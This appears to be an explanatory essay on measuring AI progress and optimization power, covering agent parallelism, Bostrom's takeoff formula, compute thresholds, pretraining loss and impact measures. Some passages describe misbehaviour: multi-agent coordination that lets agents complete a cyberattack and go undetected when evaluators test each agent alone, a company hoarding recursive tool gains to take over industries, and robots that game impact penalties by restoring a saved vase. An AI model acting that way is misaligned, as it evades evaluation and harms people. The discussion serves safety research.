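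Adding agents can help at one stage of a project and not at another. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes having 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. At first there were hundreds of separate tests to pass, so each agent could work on a different one. But when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, they all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so 16 agents were no better than one.

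Carlini solved this by using an existing compiler for most of the kernel's files and the new one for the rest, so that each agent could look for bugs in different files. Some pairs of files still worked separately but failed together, and finding them took further tests. The team eventually produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux, for just under $20,000. The agents made progress again because Carlini had found a way to divide the problem, and adding more agents wouldn't have got them moving again.

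### Dividing work in very large groups

These experiments couldn't test what a much larger group of agents achieved in September 2026, when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in a finite time. The proof settled a question that had been open for about 90 years. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 agents found the proof, and the proof-checking language Lean has verified it. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) puts the time at 88 hours, which comes to 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of work for one agent.

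The proof shows that a group can be productive with far more than the seven or eight agents at which some of the experiments found a peak. It doesn't show that the agents' power added up. If all 10,000 agents had searched independently for the whole proof, they would have had only 13.3 bits more optimization power than one agent working for the same time. But a long proof consists of many intermediate results that all have to be true, and agents can work on these separately once they have a suitable plan. Finding the plan may be much harder to divide. To learn how much the number of agents contributed, OpenAI could give the same problem to 100 or 1,000 copies of the same model.

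Communication between agents can also matter far more than their number. Suppose a cyberattack has five steps, and each try at a step has a 1% chance of success. An isolated agent that gets one try at each step has a one in 10 billion chance of completing the attack. With 700 isolated agents, the chance that any succeeds is still only about one in 14 million. But if the agents take turns, each continuing from the last step anyone has completed, 700 tries give them an 83% chance of finishing.

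In this example, sharing progress lets the 700 agents work on separate parts of the task instead of each attempting all of it. An evaluator who tested the agents one at a time would greatly underestimate what the group could do, and multiplying one agent's chance of success by 700 would barely correct the estimate. The evaluator would also need to know whether the agents could communicate and build on each other's progress, and whether they would choose to pursue the same goal.

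## Do claims about the speed and limits of AI progress need a common unit?

Claims that predict a growth curve for AI progress need a unit, because the same history can look explosive in one unit and steady in another, but claims about when AI will reach particular milestones don't. Researchers track progress with proxies such as the amount of computation used in training, and different proxies give different dates for when it sped up. Claims about limits have a similar problem, because a limit that holds for one measure may not hold for another.

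### Bostrom's formula

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom models the growth of an AI's intelligence with the equation

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Superintelligence 6*, a post from an online reading group on the book *Superintelligence*, defines optimization power as the effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance as how hard it is to make the system smarter. At first people supply the effort. Once the system can do much of the work itself, each gain in its intelligence also adds to the effort, which may speed up the next gain.

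Bostrom uses "optimization power" to mean an input, while Yudkowsky's improbability measure scores a result. A laboratory that spends a billion dollars and discovers nothing has supplied a lot of optimization power in Bostrom's sense but achieved none by Yudkowsky's measure.

The equation has the same form as Ohm's law, in which current equals voltage divided by resistance. Ohm's law is informative because engineers can measure all three quantities separately. *What is optimization power, formally?* objects that Bostrom defines optimization power only in terms of recalcitrance and the rate of change, which are just as vague. If progress slows, we can then always conclude that recalcitrance has risen, so no result could count against the equation.

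MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* defends Bostrom against the computer scientist Ernest Davis. It notes that Bostrom meant the equations "for illustration only" and called the idea that intelligence has one dimension a simplifying assumption. In one of Bostrom's examples, intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months, but he adds that recalcitrance would not really stay constant as the system neared the physical limits of information processing.

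Bostrom's main conclusion can be stated without the equations. He thinks that the takeoff, meaning the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, will probably be fast (minutes to days) or moderate (months or years) rather than slow (decades or centuries). To tell these apart, we need only agree on which systems count as human-level and superintelligent, and then compare the dates. But if the equations are only illustrations, a fast takeoff has to be supported by other evidence.

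### The same assumption in two units

Predicting how long a takeoff will last requires putting numbers into the formula, so the units matter. Suppose a system works by testing designs and keeping the best. It can currently test 1,024 designs before its deadline, which scores roughly 10 bits on the improbability measure. We assume that effort is proportional to intelligence and that recalcitrance is constant, so intelligence doubles every year. The table compares what happens if "intelligence" means the number of designs with what happens if it means the score in bits.

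| Time | Number of designs doubles | Score in bits doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,024 designs (10 bits) | 1,024 designs (10 bits) |
| 1 year | 2,048 designs (11 bits) | About a million designs (20 bits) |
| 2 years | 4,096 designs (12 bits) | About a trillion designs (40 bits) |
| 3 years | 8,192 designs (13 bits) | About 10²⁴ designs (80 bits) |

Both columns follow from the same sentence about effort and recalcitrance. If we described the first column in bits too, intelligence would grow by one bit a year. For effort to stay proportional to intelligence, recalcitrance must then rise as fast as intelligence does. So whether recalcitrance is constant depends partly on the unit used to measure intelligence.

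The unit of effort matters just as much. Suppose intelligence starts at 1, recalcitrance stays at 1, and time is measured in years. After one year, intelligence reaches 2.25 if effort equals the square root of intelligence, reaches 2.72 if effort equals intelligence, and becomes infinite if effort equals the square of intelligence. Anyone using the formula therefore has to know how much more effort a system supplies when its intelligence doubles.

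Real measures of effort can differ a lot. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, discusses this figure in METR's *Notes*, a collection of short research updates. He argues that under standard economic assumptions, it implies that coding agents have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. Using eight in Bostrom's formula would give a very different forecast from using two.

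The choice of unit can even determine whether progress grows to infinity. Suppose a system fails every task at first, but its failure rate drops by 10 percentage points a year. After 9 years it fails one task in 10, after 9.9 years one in 100, and after 10 years none. Its failure rate falls at a constant speed over those 10 years, while its average number of tasks per failure grows to infinity.

### Hanson's objections

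Yudkowsky had relied on the same kind of feedback in a 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky called it "recursivity", meaning how fast a competitor's output becomes a resource for its next improvement.

Suppose engineers double the speed of computer chips every 18 months. If the engineers were programs running on those chips, the first doubling would take 18 months, the second 9 months, the third 4.5 months, and so on. The chips would become infinitely fast after 36 months. But if each doubling took twice as much design work as the one before, every doubling would still take 18 months. Faster engineers also couldn't shorten the time needed to build factories and run experiments.

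Hanson tested the idea on an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools by using each to improve the others. It intends to keep the improvements to itself until it can take over most of the world's industries. Hanson granted that tools sometimes improve each other quickly, but said that such bursts usually end soon. He thought no more than three in human history had been large and long enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy.

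Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better tools for building tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. If recursive improvement were enough for a takeover, this team should have had a good chance. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

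Hanson also listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. For instance, information leaks and shared standards keep competitors close together, while a design that depends on a few crucial choices spreads them apart. Yudkowsky accepted the list but added recursivity. He thought recursivity and the advantages that build up from earlier wins explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson wasn't sure what recursivity meant, and didn't see why AI systems would build up more of an advantage than teams of people with tools.

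Engelbart's failure is weak evidence about AI that does research. His tools helped people with part of their work, but people still had to think of the improvements, and the tools didn't make them think faster. Hanson's point about small insights is harder to answer, because it gives a reason one team might fall behind the rest of the world even with very good tools.

In a 2013 report, Yudkowsky called the key issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning the ability to use computing power or better algorithms to produce mental work, which then produces larger or better minds. People can study these returns without a universal unit of optimization power. They could choose one measure of progress, check whether successive doublings take less time, and see how soon rivals catch up. The results would apply only to that measure.

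### Training compute and thresholds

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. It measures effort, but governments use it as a sign of what the resulting model can do. Caputo (2025) observed in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that AI laws largely assumed more advanced AI would come from more pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as having models reason before they answer.

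A disclosure by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this assumption look even weaker. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that this figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

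California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that such a threshold could miss some capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said relying on it had already left an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. McCandlish expected this to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

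A lower threshold would not stay adequate for long. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so developers can reach the same capability a year later with about a sixth of the compute. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about 15 months, so lowering the threshold tenfold would offset only those 15 months of progress.

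A threshold of 10²⁵ operations would also cover more developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that it could impose costs on smaller companies and help better-funded ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the threshold is about a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ operations associated with leading models. Kaplan's disclosure four days later showed that some frontier models had taken less than a tenth of that 10²⁷ figure.

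The problem may be worse for international agreements. One proposal, Plan A, would let developers publish better algorithms because inspectors would monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them. backslashN worries that clusters too small to monitor may already be enough to train dangerous models, or may soon be.

Compute thresholds can still identify developers whose models deserve a closer look, since compute remains an important resource. But a model below the threshold isn't necessarily weak. McCandlish argued that rules should also consider what a model can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research. Testing a model's capabilities would be harder than counting operations, but the tests wouldn't become outdated every time someone found a better algorithm.

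### Efficiency isn't a single number either

The sixfold estimate is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that nearly all the evidence suggests a severalfold improvement each year, possibly tenfold or more, but that changing some statistical assumptions could alter certain estimates nearly tenfold. A tenfold cut in the threshold would offset about 25 months of progress at threefold a year, or 12 months at tenfold a year.

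Some of the uncertainty comes from what people count. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the published methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If we can multiply these gains, efficiency improved about 44-fold in six years, which is less than doubling each year. This is far below sixfold a year, but the experiments used at most 10¹⁹ operations, and gains at that scale may not match those at the frontier.

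Some improvements work better in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that improves efficiency by only 10% in a run of 10²⁰ operations but fourfold in a run of 10²⁵. This matters for forecasts that AI will rapidly improve its own software without more hardware. If past efficiency gains came partly from larger training runs, progress may slow when the runs stop growing.

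How much this weakens the forecast depends on how people measure algorithmic progress. If we compare algorithms ten years apart at today's scale, we credit the new ones with benefits that nobody could have had on the old hardware. The distortion is much smaller if we compare algorithms every few months at the scale then in use. Davidson guesses that companies use this second method, so he expects only a small effect. He calls on them to publish the data that would settle the question.

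### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For each word or part of a word, we take minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and average the results. If a model gives every correct word a probability of one in four, its loss is 1.39 nats and its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, is 4.

Pretraining loss and the improbability measure can both be expressed in bits, because both use logarithms of probabilities. But loss measures how well a model predicts text, while the improbability measure rates how good an outcome the model brings about. A model could become much better at predicting the next word of a chess commentary without winning any more games.

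In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) published the losses of the company's models and proposed perplexity as a shared measure for AI developers. He argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, analyzed the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

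The break may not mean that progress will stay this fast. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and benefited from two years of research all at once. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the curve's shape might be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample was small.

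Loss also doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz similarly points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Someone tracking only loss would have thought that OpenAI made hardly any progress in that time.

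The acceleration appears much earlier in measures of what models can do. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* compares Epoch's index, which combines results from many benchmarks, with METR's time horizon. The time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

| Stand-in | When progress sped up | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | April 2024 | 90% |
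| METR time horizon | October 2024 | 40% |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | About 600% |

The capability indexes don't show the 2026 break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesize that this is because models differ in how much they benefit from producing more text before they answer.

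The percentages in the table aren't comparable, because steps that are equal on one scale may be unequal on another. Even on a single scale, equal steps may differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30 minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

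Pachocki also proposed that developers set common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached some milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. As Lorica explains, developers would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the wait to find better training methods.

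A limit on loss alone would have treated GPT-4o and o3 the same. It would also be hard to apply across companies, because differences in data and in how models divide up text affect the scores. Mowshowitz thinks the trend within one company's models is still worth publishing, and that doesn't require the common unit that a shared limit would need.

### How much a controller can do with a little information

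Some claims about the limits of AI rely on information theory. An AI can't steer what it knows nothing about, so an AI with little information might be able to have only a small effect. The theorem about bits lost over a distance can't show this, because it assumes an agent that doesn't observe its surroundings. The physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a limit for agents that do.

Their theorem concerns entropy, the average uncertainty about which state a system is in. A system that is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 states has 10 bits of entropy. The result in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2000) is

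ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X; C)

ΔH(closed) is the entropy a controller removes when it observes the system first. ΔH(open) is the most entropy any controller could remove without observing the system. I(X; C) is the mutual information between the system's initial state X and the controller's state C, which measures how much the controller has learned about the system. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2004) shows that each bit the controller gathers allows at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

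A dial's pointer is equally likely to be at any of 1,024 positions, so its position has 10 bits of entropy. A controller can turn the pointer by any amount, but turning it without looking leaves every position equally likely. A controller that sees which eighth of the dial the pointer is in has 3 bits of information and can turn the pointer to an eighth of its choice, which reduces the entropy to 7 bits. A controller that sees the exact position can remove all 10 bits.

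A disk might hold a million random bits that anyone with a 50-bit password can overwrite. An AI without the password has about one chance in 10¹⁵ of guessing it. Once it learns the password, it can write anything on the disk, so 50 bits of information let it remove a million bits of entropy. Its empowerment, measured by what it can choose to write on the disk, rises from about a billionth of a bit to a million bits.

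This doesn't contradict the theorem, because ΔH(open) is the most a controller could remove from any starting distribution, including one in which the password is always the same. A controller with that password built in could overwrite the disk without observing anything. ΔH(open) is therefore a million bits, and the theorem limits the AI that learned the password to 1,000,050 bits. This limit is correct, but it doesn't show that an AI with only 50 bits of information can't do much.

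The theorem also doesn't limit the improbability score. The table compares the two measures, using a random dial position or random disk contents as the baseline for the improbability score.

| Case | Information gathered | Entropy removed | Improbability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dial starts at random, and the controller sets it to the best position | 10 bits | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Dial starts at random, and the controller sets it to the worst position | 10 bits | 10 bits | 0 bits |
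| Dial always starts at the worst position, and the controller sets it to the best | 0 bits | 0 bits | 10 bits |
| AI learns the password and writes exactly the contents it wants | 50 bits | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits |

In the third case, the controller can't remove any entropy because there was no uncertainty about the dial's position to begin with, but it still achieves the best of 1,024 outcomes. Someone who used the theorem to argue that this controller couldn't optimize at all would be confusing uncertainty about the dial's position with how good that position is.

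Researchers can sometimes extend a limit to other measures, but each extension needs its own proof. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) notes that Delvenne and Sandberg extended Touchette and Lloyd's analysis from entropy to a more general class of costs. The result still depends on the choice of costs.

Physics also sets a limit, because any entropy that a controller removes from a system has to go somewhere else, as with Yudkowsky's switch. Overwriting the million random bits at room temperature must therefore release at least 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules of heat, which is far too little to be a practical constraint. This minimum is the same whether the disk holds holiday photographs or the control software for a power grid.

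## Has the search for a formal measure been worth the effort?

The search has been worth a modest effort, mostly where researchers already knew what they wanted a measure for. For example, developers who need to limit how much training changes a chatbot have a formula that works well enough. The search for a general measure of optimization power has produced much less, although it has clarified why one is hard to find.

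### What a useful measure does

A new measure can prove useful in at least five ways:

- It lets someone prove a result that would be hard to prove, or even to state, without it.
- It settles a dispute.
- It predicts the result of an experiment.
- It guides a design.
- It shows that a question was confused.

Shannon's measure of information did several of these things at once. Suppose a telegraph line flips 10% of the bits sent through it. The obvious remedy is to repeat each bit and take the majority. Sending every bit three times cuts the errors to 2.8%, and sending it five times cuts them to 0.9%, but the line is then three or five times slower. Getting rid of nearly all the errors this way would slow the line almost to a standstill.

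Shannon proved in 1948 that this is wrong. The line has a capacity of 0.53 bits for each bit sent, the same figure as for the button that worked 90% of the time. For any rate below the capacity, some code makes errors as rare as we like, but no code does so above it. This theorem would be hard to state without a measure of information. Engineers didn't find practical codes that came close to the limit until the 1990s, but in the meantime they could calculate how much improvement was still possible.

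Dovetail's *How theory can help AI safety* also points out that because any medium of communication has a bit rate, engineers didn't need to build separate lines for text, sound and video.

Theory can also help without producing exact numbers. Programmers avoid algorithms whose running time grows with the cube of the input size, usually without calculating the time in seconds. Chaos theory gives forecasters a strong reason not to predict the weather a month ahead. Dovetail hopes for results of this kind, such as a proof that some outcome becomes exponentially unlikely, and doesn't expect its work to let anyone calculate solutions directly. A measure of optimization therefore shouldn't be rejected just because nobody can compute it for a real AI system.

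### The record so far

| Measure | Tests it passes | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Improbability measure | Shows that a question was confused | "How strongly does this optimize?" has no answer until someone supplies a baseline and a ranking. The score itself hasn't become part of any standard method. |
| Least-disturbance measure | None yet | It separates useful change from wasted motion, but researchers proved the related limit on training without it. |
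| Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) | Predicts experiments, in part | Scores fell as agents became more random, as they should. The experiments were small, and the scores depend on which goals the researchers consider. |
| KL divergence in training | Proves a result, predicts experiments and guides designs | It limits the possible gain in reward, and developers use it as a penalty. It doesn't compare different training methods reliably. |
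| Quantilizer bound | Proves a result and guides designs | It limits expected harm even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. It requires a trusted distribution that really is safe. |

KL divergence has the best record, although Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it in 1951 as a tool for statisticians, not as a measure of optimization. It works in training because developers use it more narrowly, to measure how far a model has moved from its starting point. For best-of-n, it let Gao and colleagues predict results well beyond the data they had fitted, but it failed when they used it to compare how much two different methods had optimized.

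The least-disturbance measure may prove more useful in future. It is the smallest divergence that could have achieved a given gain, so dividing it by the actual divergence shows how much of the change was necessary. For best-of-1,024 with normally distributed rewards, the gain required 5.3 nats and the method used 5.9, so about 90% of the change was necessary. If a reinforcement learning run used 20 nats to achieve the same gain, only about a quarter of the change would have been necessary. Developers could use this ratio to spot training that changes a model in ways unrelated to the reward, but they would still have to find out whether those changes were harmful.

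MEG has had less influence on experiments than one might expect. MacDermott and colleagues called their experiments preliminary, and the two later studies of goal-directedness in language models used other methods. MEG also hasn't settled whether goal-directedness is objective. Rajcic and Søgaard argued against measuring it objectively the year after MEG appeared.

The most useful result of the search for a general formula is probably the theorem that rules most formulas out. It shows that the only measure with all six properties in *Optimisation Measures* is expected utility with a particular zero and unit. Anyone who wants a measure can either use expected utility or decide which property to give up.

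### What the researchers concluded

The post that contains the theorem gives several reasons why its whole project might be misguided. One is that utility may already be the right concept, because a utility function measures how well an optimizer has done. Shannon, by contrast, had something to add to probability, because a probability doesn't directly measure information.

Another reason is that the analogy with Shannon may have encouraged people to look for a formula without a clear use for it. The post suggests that clear uses should guide the search because they provide feedback. For example, people can test whether a formula helps them set a limit on training, but they can argue indefinitely about whether it captures what optimization really is. One commenter thought both sides had found a natural concept, one side utility and the other optimization, and that maximizing a utility function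 is a special case of optimization with extra structure.

LessWrong's entry on optimization, which Yudkowsky edited in May 2026, describes the mathematics as "only laws and general principles for reasoning about optimization". It adds that people often can't apply the mathematics directly, just as they often can't with probability theory.

The comparison with probability theory is partly fair. Nobody calculates the exact probability that a friend will be late, but we can still use probability theory to conclude that a flat tire and a lost phone on the same morning are less likely than a flat tire alone. However, people trust probability theory partly because they can apply it directly to card games and insurance and check the results. The improbability measure has few such applications beyond simple cases like best-of-n sampling.

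The entry also shows that the definition hasn't quite settled. It first defines optimization power as how surprising the result would be if there were no optimizer. Taken literally, this gives 226 bits to every order of a shuffled pack of cards. But its example, a one-in-a-million solution, counts all results at least as good, as the 2008 formula does.

Dovetail gives "optimization power" yet another meaning, the amount of optimization per unit of time, following physics, where power is energy divided by time. A system that achieved 20 bits of optimization in four seconds would have a power of 5 bits per second. Bostrom used the same term for the effort that goes into improving an AI. Dovetail acknowledges that researchers haven't agreed on what optimization is, even informally.

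Even so, Dovetail bets in *Our research agenda* that general properties, such as how strong an optimizer a system is, largely explain which AI systems are safe, and that mathematics is a more efficient way to understand these properties than experiments on existing models. Dovetail admits that its research problems lack well-defined success criteria, which makes it hard to tell whether the approach is working.

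One question Dovetail wants to answer is how likely different outcomes for the future are if an AI maximizes a utility function that differs slightly from human values. Dovetail says there are no theorems on this question. The theorems of Cross and colleagues cover part of it, but they don't give the probability that training would produce a catastrophic value function.

In early 2025, Altair assessed the group's early results in *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*. Four fellows had worked about 1,000 hours in total, at a cost of about $24,000 from a $60,000 grant. They had written four explanations of existing research and two posts with small original results, but no papers. Altair reported having produced no result in three years of research, but thought that useful progress in this field usually takes longer than the fellows' three months.

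A later fellow, Santiago Cifuentes, worked on a more definite problem, according to *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks and discussion*. A 2025 theorem states that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. Cifuentes extended this to agents that act partly at random and to environments that an agent can't fully observe. The original theorem describes an agent's competence by how often the agent fails and how many steps its goals involve. The proof needs these quantities and doesn't use a general measure of optimization power.

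### Four uses proposed in 2021

Adam Shimi, who worked on defining goal-directedness, originally argued that such work should start with philosophical intuitions because arguments about AI risk depend on them. In *Applications for Deconfusing Goal-Directedness* (Shimi, 2021), he concluded that ignoring applications had slowed him down. Without them, he couldn't check whether a digression was relevant, and he had overlooked promising approaches. He listed four uses for a theory of goal-directedness, which we can compare with what followed.

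The first was to explain which systems might develop goals such as self-preservation and gathering resources. Shimi wanted high goal-directedness to be a necessary condition for developing such goals. MEG comes close to meeting this requirement, but its score confirms behavior we have already seen, and we wanted a warning beforehand. For example, a device that has ten chances to protect its power supply and takes all of them scores 10 bits for that goal.

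The second was to replace the assumption that an AI acts optimally. AlphaGo is very good at Go but not perfect, and a theory that covers only perfect play may not apply to anything people build. Shimi thought goal-directedness was more about really trying to reach a goal than about reaching it. Everitt and colleagues' 2025 measure fits this view because it compares a model's performance with what the model could achieve if it fully used its abilities. MEG also works for agents that are far from optimal.

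The third was to give the worry about learned optimizers a firmer basis. Shimi expected some dangerous systems to pursue goals without any internal search or explicit objective. The agent that ran to the right instead of looking for the coin supports this view. Researchers could in principle use MEG to identify the agent's goal by moving the coin and comparing how well each goal predicted its path. But people had already noticed the problem by watching the agent play.

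The fourth was to explain why an AI that does what its overseer would approve of seems less goal-directed than one that maximizes a long-term objective. Shimi shared this intuition but couldn't justify it. MONA, a later training method, uses a similar idea by shortening the agent's planning horizon. An agent trained with MONA might pursue approval at each step as single-mindedly as another agent pursues a distant reward, so it wouldn't necessarily score lower on a general measure of goal-directedness.

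Measures of goal-directedness have therefore clearly served only the second of Shimi's purposes. Researchers made progress on the fourth by measuring and controlling something more specific than goal-directedness.

### A comparison with impact measures

Research on impact measures faced similar problems but had a definite use from the start. An impact measure is a formula for how much an AI changes the world. Developers would subtract it from the AI's reward, so that a robot fetching a box wouldn't knock over a vase, even if nobody had told it to avoid vases.

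Like optimization power, impact depends on the baseline. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind showed in small simulated worlds how the wrong baseline can go wrong:

- If the baseline is the state of the world at the start, a robot may take a person's sushi off a conveyor belt to stop them from eating it, because eating it can't be undone.
- If the baseline is what would have happened had the robot never acted, a robot rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back. The vase would have broken anyway, so letting it break counts as no impact.

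Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems. The person would eat the sushi if the robot did nothing, so the robot has no reason to interfere. Once the robot has saved the vase, doing nothing leaves it safe, so putting it back counts as an impact.

In a 2019 online debate about whether this work would help with much more powerful AI, Rohin Shah doubted that an impact measure could be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let an AI do anything useful. Curing a common disease and starting an epidemic both change the world enormously. A penalty large enough to prevent the epidemic might also prevent the cure, unless the measure accounted for which one people wanted. The same problem arises when a tornado scores higher than a builder on KL divergence.

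The dispute didn't produce an impact measure that everyone trusts, but the work gave researchers specific failures to fix. Alex Turner had proposed measuring impact by how much an action changes an agent's ability to achieve various goals, and his proposal also led to theorems about when agents tend to seek power. Shimi hoped to use those theorems in his own work.

The researchers could see that a baseline was bad because it made a simulated robot do something absurd. A bad measure of optimization power usually just gives a number that seems wrong, and people who don't share that intuition can keep using the measure.

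### How long to keep looking

Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, argues that researchers should be patient and not demand experiments, because powerful AI agents don't exist yet and building one just to study it would be too dangerous. Alan Turing worked out the theory of computation in 1936 without experiments, and people have worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before building large quantum computers. Altair adds that nuclear physicists got the first reactions and detonations mostly right on the first try.

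A critic replied in the comments that we hear about the few abstract theories that proved useful but not the many that didn't, and that computation may be unusual in having such a neat definition. The critic also said that researchers can already test theories of agency on people and current AI models. If a theory doesn't apply to either, it's unclear why anyone should expect it to apply to the first powerful AI. Another commenter answered that most experiments lead nowhere too, and that thinking from first principles produced information theory and much of relativity. The critic thought those theories succeeded only because scientists later tested them.

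Altair's historical examples support open-ended theory less than they seem to. Turing's 1936 paper answered David Hilbert's precise 1928 question of whether a mechanical procedure could decide if any given logical statement was provable. Enrico Fermi's team built many smaller test piles before the first reactor ran in 1942. Shannon worked for a telephone company. Concepts can take decades to mature, but these researchers had ways to tell whether they were making progress.

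There may not be decades left before powerful AI arrives. The forum question *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, from March 2026, reports a common view that theory can't be finished in time if powerful AI arrives soon, and that warning the public matters more. However, in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), Vladimir Nesov argued that even unfinished research is worth having, because future AI researchers could take it up and finish it.

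One researcher answered the forum question by reporting that language models were good at finding known facts and writing code but "almost always useless" for new theory. A colleague was still testing newer models when somebody asked about them. In September 2026, however, OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem with a proof that Lean has verified, so proving theorems may soon be the easy part. But that problem stated exactly what counted as a solution, and nobody has written a satisfactory statement of this kind for a measure of optimization power. Faster proofs won't help much until researchers say what they want the measure to do.

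Funders still support theoretical work. Dovetail (2025) announced a grant from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, and the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) advertised further fellowships funded by ARIA. According to ALTER (2026), an Israeli research organization, Vanessa Kosoy's work on a mathematical theory of agents has funding until about the end of 2027. This funding doesn't show what the funders think of measures of optimization in particular.

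The field is also small. A December 2025 review of AI safety research by Arb Research included about 700 links from the previous year. It listed 10 works on agent foundations, a category that includes "optimization strength", and 4 on mild optimization, compared with 44 on a single family of methods for interpreting neural networks. These counts measure research effort, not the value of the work, but with so few works on the topic, ending the search would probably free few people for anything else.

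Some funders already ask for the kind of test that the search for a formal measure has lacked. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how the UK's AI Security Institute chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications, partly on feasibility and actionability. The institute also helped shortlisted applicants explain how their work would make a difference. One winning project, led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, concerns a training algorithm designed to reach different solutions with known probabilities. They plan to run it at a meaningful scale and test whether they can use those probabilities to steer training toward safer models.
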